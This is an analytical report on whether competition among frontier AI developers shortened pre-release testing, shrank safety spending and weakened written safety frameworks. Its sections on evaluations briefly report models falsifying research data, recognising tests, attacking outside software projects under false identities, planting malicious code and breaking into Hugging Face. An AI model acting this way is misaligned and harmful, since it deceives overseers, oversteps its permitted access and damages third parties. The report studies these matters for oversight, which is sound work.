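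Anthropic had earlier described its own pace more reassuringly in public than in private. In its public risk report in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of 2. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but acknowledged that the true figure might be above 2. METR calculated from the private version that one of the leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A rival reading only the public report would have underestimated how close Anthropic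 was to that threshold.

### Which information case fits?

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought the no-information case was the most realistic. It no longer is, because developers can now run the same benchmarks on their own models and their rivals'. They are less sure how fast they are progressing, and METR found that even Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret the evidence.

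From 2023 to 2025, information about developers' progress is best described as public with a delay. Rivals could tell from each launch roughly where a developer stood, and they had notice of o3 almost four months before its release. Private information is a better description of 2026. Mythos Preview and the METR assessment are both evidence that a developer could gain several months' worth of capability before its rivals could measure it. Developers may know more about each other than outsiders do, since researchers change employers and investors talk to several companies, but this is hard to document.

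If developers know how far their rivals have progressed, a rival's launch should lead them to cut precautions. This prediction fits decisions about releasing a model. The launch should matter less if progress is private, which fits decisions about training a model and using it internally, since those leave much less of a public record.

The delay also matters for mutual restraint, and Fudenberg and Koh suggested that outside evaluators such as METR could shorten it. Rivals did learn something about Anthropic's unreleased work from METR's assessment, but they learned that Anthropic was speeding up, which in Fudenberg and Koh's model is a reason to stop holding back.

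### Was there a single prize?

The founding model assumes one race with one winner. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that first place on the ECI has changed 17 times since Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that a model has typically kept it for about seven weeks. Those 17 changes include the many times a company overtook its own earlier model. Epoch's September 2026 data show that the leading company changed nine times up to June 2026, always among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Globaia counts 12 changes by November.

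Although the lead changed nine times, OpenAI held it for 86% of the days between the release of GPT-4 and that of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Google led twice in 2025, for 16 days in spring and 23 days later in the year. ProPakistani noted that Anthropic's lead in June 2026 was its first since 2024.

A company could be behind and still earn money. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, estimates that OpenAI's revenue has grown by a factor of 3 to 4 a year and Anthropic's by about 10. Anthropic was behind on the ECI for almost all of that time. Its smaller starting base made rapid growth easier, but at those rates a company with a tenth of OpenAI's revenue would overtake it in a little over two years. Anthropic may also have been ahead in the tasks its customers cared about most, as its later lead in software engineering suggests.

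So far, the market has looked more like the long race studied by Han and colleagues, in which companies earn income every round, than like a contest where the loser gets nothing. The assumption of a single prize could still prove right. If AI soon does most AI research, a lead of a few months might become permanent, and developers who expect this would already have reason to behave as if there were one prize. Revenue also pays for more computing power, as Todd points out, so a developer that loses customers while it tests a model may find it harder to build the next one.

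## Did developers test new models less before release?

Testing time is one of the few precautions that a developer can change within weeks, so if close rivals make developers less careful, testing should get shorter early on. Developers seldom say how long their own staff tested a model, and the testing dates they publish are mostly those of outside evaluators.

### How long did outside evaluators have?

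miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing windows that system cards and evaluators' reports disclose. Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model, did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, so individual entries could be wrong. The table takes its rows up to April 2026 from that list. The September 2026 rows come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

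The table lists three evaluators besides METR. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, SecureBio studies biological risks, and the UK AI Security Institute is a government body. The last column counts every weekday in the window, so the evaluator may have had fewer working days.

| Release | Model | Outside tester | Time before release | Working days, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | Recruited experts | Recruitment began about 7 months before | – |
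| February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | External groups | "A number of weeks" | – |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Recruited experts | About 2.5 months, inferred from dates | – |
| September 2024 | o1-preview | METR | 6 days | 5 |
| February 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | METR | About a week | 5 |
| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | METR | 7 days | 5 |
| April 2025 | o3 | METR | 15 days or 3 weeks | 15 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | METR | 3 weeks, with access 4 weeks before release | 15 |
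| September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK institute | Under a week | 5 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | METR | 2 weeks | 10 |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | UK institute | 8 days | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | UK institute | 3 working days | 3 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | SecureBio | 8 days | 6 |
| September 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 working days | 10 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Apollo Research | 3 days | 3 |

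The rows for GPT-4 and GPT-4o cover whole testing programmes, and OpenAI did not say how long any one person had access. From o1-preview onward, each row covers a single evaluator's work. Part of the apparent drop from months to days therefore comes from a change in what the figures measure.

The time outside testers get with new models before release has gone up and down since September 2024. METR had at most 5 working days with each of its first three models in the table, 15 each with o3 and GPT-5, and 10 each with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Mythos 5.1. (OpenAI reported 15 days for o3 and METR reported three weeks, which agree if OpenAI meant working days.) The UK institute's time with Anthropic's models went from 5 working days to 6, then to 3, and it did not get Mythos 5.1 before release. But Anthropic included the institute's cyber tests in its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, so the institute's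 access did not fall steadily either.

Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, at least 20 business days of testing is appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. GPT-5 came closest to that period. METR received a first version of the model 20 weekdays before release and delivered preliminary results after about three weeks, but it is unclear whether it kept access until the release. METR had 10 business days with Mythos 5.1. The UK institute had three with Opus 4.6, and Apollo had three with Astra.

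These comparisons are a little harsh. The code's figure is for how long good evaluation takes, so a developer might meet it through its own staff while giving outsiders three days. AEF-1, an evaluation standard from the same year, also says that 20 business days are often necessary, but that applies to substantially new systems, and several models in the table were updates of ones the evaluators already knew.

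The table includes only models for which the length of outside testing was published. Developers may be less willing to publish a short testing period, in which case the usual period is shorter than these figures suggest. The figures could also understate the usual period, because evaluators have more reason to mention how much time they had when it was too little.

### What did testers and developers say?

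In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut its testing time. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, evaluators were getting days, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4. Investing.com's *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the *Financial Times* relied on eight people familiar with the matter, who also said testing had become less thorough and had fewer resources.

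OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, citing automated tools and tests on model versions close to the final one. When another journalist asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated safety framework. Automation is a reasonable answer to the complaint about testing time, but it does less to address the concern about thoroughness.

The table only partly supports the newspaper's account. METR had just a week with GPT-4.5 that February, but it had about three weeks with o3, which OpenAI released within days of the article. METR may have had better access than other testers, or the sources may have been describing the worst cases. The account also compares the length of a long programme for GPT-4 with the access that individual testers had to later models.

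Fifteen months later, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported the same complaint across the industry. Some testers had days instead of the weeks they once had. They often shared a single connection to the model with capped use, so they could not run enough large tests to fill even a short testing period. Good tests had also become more expensive. One evaluation company said that a harder cybersecurity benchmark would require buying unpublished software flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each.

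Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that these problems arise because access is voluntary: "you have to stay on their good side." Axios quotes no developer's reply on testing windows. Evaluators know firsthand how much time they get, but they also have an interest in getting more. "Some testers" could also mean only a handful.

### How much can an evaluator learn in three days?

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. For two of them, it could read Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before answering. Apollo used six simulated settings. In one, a research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Astra produced no false labels in a further 20,000 runs with prompts that explained the harm bad data would do.

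A few days were enough to run a single task 30,000 times, but not to interpret the result. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being tested in about half the samples. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the limited time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way. More runs of the same test would not have helped much. Apollo would have needed time to build tests that the model could not recognise so easily.

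Apollo had reached a similar judgment about Claude Opus 4.6. According to miclchen, it received one version of that model 12 days before release and another 10 days before, but worked for less time than those dates suggest. It gave no formal assessment because the experiments it thought necessary would have taken too long to develop.

The UK institute found a serious problem in Astra. It put the model in simulations of difficult cybersecurity tests where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In some runs, Astra attacked outside open-source projects, for example by offering them malicious code under false identities. This happened in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But the institute could not finish testing how well monitors would catch the model during long tasks, and it said limited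 time had reduced the depth of its analysis. OpenAI published these limits in the system card and released the model.

A longer testing window does not guarantee an independent check. METR spent its 10 working days with Mythos 5.1 on three sets of tasks, but it based its assessment mainly on material from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. This material gave METR a much broader view than it could have built itself in two weeks.

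*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that assessors' access usually depends on private contracts, and that developers can strongly influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. The paper proposes four levels of assurance for AI audits and places the best current practice at the lowest level.

### Did developers test more themselves?

Testing by outsiders during their access windows is a small part of all testing. Anthropic ran most of its evaluations of Mythos 5.1 in-house, and OpenAI reports extensive internal testing of Astra. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, used the equivalent of 200,000 hours on an A100 chip, not counting the computing used to run the attacking models. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks to see how Astra would have behaved,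 and its experts supervised the model as it attacked a browser and an operating system.

These numbers make it implausible that total testing, measured by computing power, fell between GPT-4 and Astra. They are weaker evidence of whether testing kept up with the danger. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity, meaning it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. A model like that needs more checks than GPT-4 did, but nobody knows how many more.

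Developers have also begun to test earlier. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argued that release was no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal tests. After the incident, OpenAI made Astra pass alignment tests before its own staff could use it widely, and paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. Counting testing time back from the release date does not show whether a company took precautions of this kind.

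### Why did the UK institute lose access?

The UK institute did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before release, which is the clearest reduction in testing in the record, but competition may not explain it. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) recounts a *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had declined to provide the model and that this caused concern in the British government. A few weeks earlier, the institute had disclosed 19 unauthorised actions during cyber tests, 17 of them involving the previous model, Mythos 5. One agent had tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

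Anthropic was offering Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations at the time. This restriction cannot be the whole reason, because the institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar one.

Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the institute would not get the next models from either company. In October Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said that the institute would keep its access, following what *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) calls a White House hold. If the American government caused the interruption, it is evidence about relations between two states and very little about a race between companies. It is less certain that the hold also covered Mythos 5.1. Whatever the reason, the institute lost its chance to find flaws that Anthropic could have fixed before launch.

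### Did developers publish less about their tests?

In 2025, three developers released notable models without the usual report at launch. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March and published a model card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card in the second half of August.

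The Google case is more worrying than OpenAI's because Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the world and people were already using it. Labeling the release experimental did not make it less dangerous. Still, a late model card is only evidence of late reporting, since Google and xAI could have finished their tests on time and been slow to write them up.

A card can also leave out the strongest version of a model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 Thinking did not cover GPT-5.4 Pro. In the earlier GPT-5 card, OpenAI said it had not repeated the tests for the Pro version because Pro was the same model working on several attempts in parallel, which made the standard version's results a good proxy. That reasoning is sensible for questions about a model's character but less convincing for dangerous capabilities, since customers pay for Pro because it can do more.

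The system cards from September 2026 were long and came out promptly. Anthropic's is dated 1 September and runs to more than 200 pages. OpenAI published the card for Astra on the day of release and corrected it several times that month, once to expand on the limits of its alignment tests.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose, including matters far from safety testing, such as the wages of people who prepare training data. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives an average of 37 for October 2023. The average rose to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

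Scores are not directly comparable across editions. For the first edition, researchers searched for public information on 10 developers. For the second, 14 developers supplied their own reports, which probably raised the scores. The 2025 edition added new questions and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. These newcomers cannot explain the whole fall, because earlier participants' scores fell too. Meta went from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, according to AlgeriaTech News' *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*. The new questions might explain some of those drops.

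In the 2025 index, companies were most secretive about their training data and the computing power they used for training, both of which rivals would like to know about. Competition could therefore lower scores on the index without making any company less careful.

### Did short windows follow rivals' launches?

The September 2026 releases look most like a race. OpenAI released Astra two days after Anthropic released Fable 5.1, and The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* describes the launch as part of a race. Apollo had three days to test Astra, and the UK institute ran out of time. Another week of testing would have left OpenAI without a new model to compete with Fable 5.1 for another week. But nothing published shows that OpenAI chose its release date for this reason, and Anthropic, under the same competition, gave METR twice as much time as it had for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

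METR already had little time to test new models before DeepSeek's R1 cut into OpenAI's lead in January 2025, the second point at which competition might have reduced testing. It had six days with o1-preview in September 2024 and about a week with models that OpenAI and Anthropic released in February 2025.

Two OpenAI releases suggest that competition did not always shorten testing. OpenAI's testers started on GPT-4o in early March 2024, just after Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had overtaken GPT-4, and had about ten weeks before the launch. In July 2025, METR received its first version of GPT-5 the day after xAI released Grok 4, and OpenAI waited another four weeks before releasing the model. Anthropic went further in April 2026, deciding against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview while the public rankings were close.

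The founding model fits the evidence better over the longer period. OpenAI was far ahead when it released GPT-4 after months of outside testing, and the gap had closed by the time evaluators were getting a week. GPT-4o fits this account less well, because its long testing programme began after OpenAI had lost the lead. Testing may also have become shorter for practical reasons. GPT-4 was a new kind of system with few established tests. By late 2024, evaluators had tools they could reuse, and developers were releasing models too often to spend half a year testing each one.

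## Did spending on safety shrink?

Race models predict that competition lowers the share of a developer's resources that goes to safety, but not necessarily the total amount. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, for instance, developers shift resources from safety to speed when they face more rivals. Developers' actual budgets have grown so fast that a developer could spend far more on safety each year even as safety's share of its budget fell.

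EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, up from $2.334 billion a year earlier. If a developer with the same totals had put 10% of the earlier sum, or $233 million, into safety and then doubled its safety spending to $467 million, the share would have fallen to 5.2%. Keeping the share at 10% would have taken $895 million.

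Whether the sum or the share matters more depends on the kind of safety work. A method for detecting deception can protect every later model, so the sum is a reasonable guide to that kind of research. The share is a better guide to testing new models and watching for misuse, because the amount needed grows with the company.

### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023 OpenAI announced Superalignment, a team meant to work out how to control AI systems smarter than all humans combined. The company promised it "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reported, based on six people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to that.

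One of the six said that OpenAI never told the team how to calculate the promised 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first with most of it in the fourth year. The promise also covered only the computing power that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so safety's share could shrink even if OpenAI kept the promise. If the company's total had doubled every year after that, 20% of the 2023 amount would have been 10% of the total after one year and 2.5% after three.

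In practice, OpenAI gave the team much less computing power through its ordinary budget, which it reviewed every quarter. Teams could ask for extra chips between reviews, but managers routinely turned down Superalignment's requests. The team published experiments in December 2023 on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but a source told Kahn that the lack of computing power held back its more ambitious ideas. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team received about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

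Kahn's sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to his questions. But Jan Leike, who had led the team with Ilya Sutskever, wrote publicly when he resigned in May 2024 that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. His account makes the central claim credible, even if the exact percentage is uncertain.

OpenAI dissolved the team the same month, after both leaders had left, and reassigned the remaining 25 or so people. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that their work would become part of the company's broader research. Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, the president, then described an approach that put more weight on testing models in development and less on theories for controlling future ones. That approach may have been a better use of researchers' time. But it replaced a named team and a numerical promise, so outsiders no longer had a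 figure they could hold the company to.

The timing does not fit the founding model well, and internal politics explains it better than a closing gap does. OpenAI was about ten months ahead of its nearest rival in August 2023 and lost the lead in February 2024, so pressure from a close rival should have been strongest after that. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Altman, the board reversed the decision, and the team lost its most influential advocate. Another said the problem had existed from the beginning.

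Competition may still have played a part. Leike also wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and a company can put products first because it expects rivals to catch up. But none of Kahn's sources said managers refused the team chips because of a rival.

### What Anthropic's accounts show

Anthropic published its accounts in October 2026, before selling shares to the public. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses them to set limits on how the company divided its computing budget. Serving paying customers took at most 38% of the budget in 2025 and at most 27% in the first half of 2026. The rest, at least 62% and then at least 73%, went to research, model development, internal use and free users. Spending on safety research is somewhere in that remainder.

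Gan also cites a more direct figure from Anthropic, that safety used about 6% of its research computing in one week of 2026. Safety research's share of the company's total computing that week could not have been higher, since research computing is part of that total. For comparison, Gan notes that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, a wider category than safety research.

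One week is a small sample. The share could be higher just before a launch, when safety teams are testing a new model, and lower during a large training run. Without a similar figure for an earlier year, we also can't tell whether the share was rising or falling.

The figure does make it unlikely that Anthropic's spending on safety computing fell. Anthropic's budget grew almost fourfold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. If the week was typical and research took a similar share of the budget in both periods, safety spending would have fallen only if safety had taken more than 23% of research computing in the first half of 2025, a larger share than OpenAI promised Superalignment.

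Gan assumes a 5% safety share both here and in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, so the figure is not evidence of what any developer spends.

Safety's share also depends on which budget it is measured against. Gan cites estimates that research and development took about three-quarters of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024 and about half in 2025. If safety had taken 6% of research and development computing in both years, its share of all computing would have fallen by a third, from 4.5% to 3%, even though it had lost nothing relative to capability research.

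### Would more safety spending slow a developer down?

Chips were scarcer than money at Anthropic in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Anthropic says that demand for its computing power has usually exceeded supply, and that research, model development, customers and internal use all draw on a single pool. Safety researchers at such a company compete with everyone else for chips, as the Superalignment team did.

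In the founding model, any precaution slows a developer down. In Gan's model, a developer can get more computing power for safety by taking it from capability research, which delays new AI models, or from customers, which does not. In the main scenario, raising safety's share from 5% to 14.8% by taking computing power from customers lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%, but customers lose 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. If the developer concentrates the extra safety work early, when it protects against more of the later danger, the chance falls to 51% with the same loss of service.

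A developer could therefore spend more on safety without falling behind its rivals, at least for a time. But Gan takes the growth of computing power as given. If the developer loses sales by serving customers less, it may not be able to afford as many chips later, and could then face the delay it had avoided.

The model also implies that safety may fall by less than the safety share does. Gan assumes that half of what a developer learns about safety needs no dedicated computing power, because some of it comes from studying models already in use. The other half does need computing power, with diminishing returns. Under those assumptions, halving the safety share from 5% to 2.5% would slow learning by only about 15%, though nobody has measured the real figure.

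As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and with the responsible development of AI, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). This duty legally allows managers to spend on safety at the expense of profit, but it doesn't set an amount.

The same document contains evidence of pressure in the other direction. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's central plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. *Anthropic IPO filing pairs explosive growth with an $80B loss* (Almazora, 2026) quotes the company's warning that this use of AI could make capabilities advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures. Companies selling shares list many risks to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic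 was underspending on safety. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic played down how much it would give up for safety, which is plausible in a document written for investors.

### Counting people and papers

Staff numbers would avoid some of the problems with computing budgets, but the public evidence is mostly about departures. Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported in August that nearly half of OpenAI's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left. In May, Kahn had already counted at least six departures from the company's safety teams besides Leike and Sutskever.

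These departures are a serious loss of experience, but they can't be used to measure how much safety work continued. OpenAI could have hired replacements or moved people from other teams. When a safety researcher leaves one developer for another, the first company's safety staff shrinks, but the industry's does not.

Published research is easier to measure than spending. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) collected 80 papers on safe AI development from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. It included papers that a company had published on its website or whose first author listed the company as an affiliation. This leaves out unpublished work and anything shared in another form. According to the paper, publishing some results could also help competitors. Stronger competition could therefore reduce the number of papers even if the amount of research stayed the same.

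*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counts all generative AI papers and finds 969 from Google DeepMind, 64 from OpenAI and 62 from Anthropic. Dividing the 80 safety papers by these totals would not give safety's share of the papers, because the two studies used different inclusion rules. The low totals for OpenAI and Anthropic, both leading developers, also show that published papers are only a rough measure of a company's research.

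*Whose Safety?* (2026) avoids the mismatch by measuring safety papers as a share of the 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025. This suits the question better, but it covers the whole field, including universities, rather than individual developers. A developer's share can also fall while its output rises, because the total can grow quickly. NeurIPS, one of the largest of these conferences, accepted 3,218 papers in 2023 and 5,286 in 2025. A company with 20 safety papers there in 2023 and 30 in 2025 would have increased its output by half, but its share of the conference's papers would have fallen.

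### What counts as safety spending?

No frontier developer is known to regularly publish the share of its money, computing power or staff that goes to safety. To calculate that share, a developer would have to decide what counts as safety work. Much of the training that turns a raw language model into a usable assistant teaches it to follow instructions. In a common method, people compare the model's answers, and the developer trains it to produce more of the kind they prefer. This makes the model less likely to do something its user didn't want, which is a safety gain, but it also makes the model a product that people will pay for.

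Gan notes that legitimate safety research can advance capability, and that outsiders would find it harder to tell safety work from capability work than to tell training from serving customers. Tech Brew reports that Altman was also imprecise, telling the *New Yorker* that OpenAI would run "safety projects, or at least safety-adjacent projects".

The definition of safety spending can reverse the answer. The table uses the earlier example of a developer whose computing budget grew as fast as Anthropic's. It adds training in following instructions, which rises from 10% of the budget to 20%. All figures except the totals are hypothetical.

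| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing and infrastructure | $2,334 million | $8,945 million |
| Safety research and testing | $233 million | $467 million |
| Training in following instructions | $233 million | $1,789 million |
| **Safety share, narrow definition** | **10%** | **5.2%** |
| **Safety share, broad definition** | **20%** | **25.2%** |

Under the narrow definition, which counts only research and testing, safety's share halves, as the race models would predict, even though safety spending doubles. Under the broad definition, which also counts the training, safety spending grows almost fivefold and its share rises by a quarter. The company could truthfully announce any of these results.

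The narrow definition is better for testing the race models because those models concern precautions that slow a developer down or reduce its sales. Even a developer that cared only about sales would train its AI systems to follow instructions.

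## Did developers weaken their written safety rules?

Written rules are easier to track over time than budgets, because developers publish their safety frameworks and outsiders can compare successive versions. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collected 43 versions from the twelve developers that had published a framework and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. When developers materially changed an existing commitment, 75% of the time they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document.

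### What the study counted

Zhu defines a commitment as any statement in which a developer undertakes to do something, however weakly. A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, its trigger, who carries it out, how strongly it binds, what the developer discloses or what a test result leads to. Replacing "will" with "may" therefore counts as material, unlike renumbering a section. The table shows the results for each revision.

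| Developer and new version | Date | Weakened, removed or moved | Strengthened | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2.0 | October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 |
| OpenAI, 2 | April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 | September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 |
| Anthropic, 3.0 | February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 |
| Microsoft, 2026 | February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 |
| Meta, 2 | April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 | April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 |
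| Naver, 2.0 | July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 |
| xAI, four revisions | February 2025 to June 2026 | 43 | 23 | 22 |

The 75% excludes the 173 new commitments in the last column. Counting those as changes lowers the share of weakenings to 48%, so developers added or strengthened slightly more commitments than they weakened. But a count can't show whether the new rules matter as much as the old ones, because it gives a promise to pause training the same weight as a promise to review the framework every six months.

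Two coding rules also raise the figure. A commitment that became stricter in one way and laxer in another counts as weakened. Without these mixed cases, the share is 70%. A commitment that lost a precise number also counts as weakened. Google DeepMind, for example, once defined one danger level as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x)" from its 2020–2024 rate, and later dropped the "2x" and the dates. The new wording is harder to enforce, but it might cover an acceleration of 1.5 times, which the old wording might not have.

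Zhu also checked whether developers told readers what they had changed. xAI published no account of any of its revisions. For the other eight revisions in the table, the developers' changelogs and announcements did not identify 64% of the material changes under a strict standard, which requires them to show that a commitment changed and in which direction. Under a lenient standard, which accepts a mention of the general type of commitment, they did not identify 30%.

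By the strict standard, 70% of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings. By the lenient standard, the figures are almost equal, at 33% and 30%. Developers mentioned the general subject of weakened and strengthened rules about equally often, but they were less likely to make clear that they had loosened a rule than that they had tightened one. Zhu does not infer that they meant to hide anything, since the people who write changelogs may be more enthusiastic about the new measures.

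### How reliable is the coding?

A Claude model helped with the first round of coding. Zhu then checked 244 of the 710 results individually and a sample of the rest. Zhu also had the model repeat the coding three times and re-examined 249 commitments where any run disagreed with the existing codes. Two other Claude models coded a sample of 50.

These two models agreed with Zhu at 0.92 on whether a commitment had become weaker or stronger, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They agreed at only about 0.6 on whether the developer had announced the change, below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. The rechecking lowered the lenient figure for unannounced changes from 53% to 30%, while the share of weakenings moved only from 77% to 75%. The evidence that developers mostly weakened existing commitments is therefore stronger than the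 evidence that they did so silently.

Only Zhu and the Claude models coded the documents, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies in the study. The coding did not obviously favour Anthropic. It weakened, removed or moved 93% of the commitments it changed in February 2026, and OpenAI did the same to 94% of those it changed in April 2025.

The sample is also small. Only seven of the twelve developers had revised their frameworks under a new version label, and Anthropic's two revisions account for 45% of the weakenings. Excluding Anthropic, the share of weakenings is 67%. Eight revisions are too few to show whether itemised changelogs identify more changes than prose announcements. Without a comparison with other industries, it is unclear whether 64% is unusually high.

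### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which matched each level of dangerous capability to a set of required safeguards. Anthropic promised to pause training, delay release or both if it became able to build more capable models before it could put the matching safeguards in place. The promise was meant to put pressure on the company itself. Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023 and later led the third version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that an early goal was to give developers a reason to work urgently on safeguards.

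Anthropic weakened the promise in October 2024 with version 2.0 of its policy. If a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. Its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy could approve faster or simpler measures if these gave the same assurance. Zhu found no mention of this change in Anthropic's account of the revision.

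Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from May 2025, still provided for pauses. If a model passed a capability threshold, the company could deploy it only with the ASL-3 safeguards in place. Anthropic also promised to pause training similarly capable models until its security met the ASL-3 standard.

According to Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the original policy already let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

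Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) removed the promise to pause. It separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. The old policy had required protection at higher levels against model theft by the most capable states, but Version 3.0 makes this a recommendation to the industry.

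Anthropic also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap and Risk Reports. The roadmap sets public goals that Anthropic calls ambitious but not binding. The reports, due every three to six months, assess the overall danger from its models, including some it uses only internally, and explain why it is going ahead with them.

### Why did Anthropic change it?

Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem. It argued that if one company paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace and the more responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It added that this had not yet happened but was likely enough to prepare for.

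Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the new version. Its thresholds had proved hard to apply. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the studies ended. Governments had acted slowly, and no company could yet carry out some of the strongest security measures alone.

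The reasons are connected because a developer without rivals could wait until an impossible safeguard became possible, while one with close rivals would lose its place by waiting. The argument also depends on Anthropic being safer than the companies that would overtake it. In Tan's model, a developer that believes it is safer than its rivals has more reason to hurry, and several developers could believe this at once.

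Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, make a good case for Anthropic's decision to drop its promise openly. They say Anthropic could instead have kept the promise and fallen behind, or kept it on paper and used the exception for rivals. Using the exception would have encouraged it to argue that its models added little to the existing danger, even if they added a lot. The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit reaching a threshold, because the admission could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard it already had in place.

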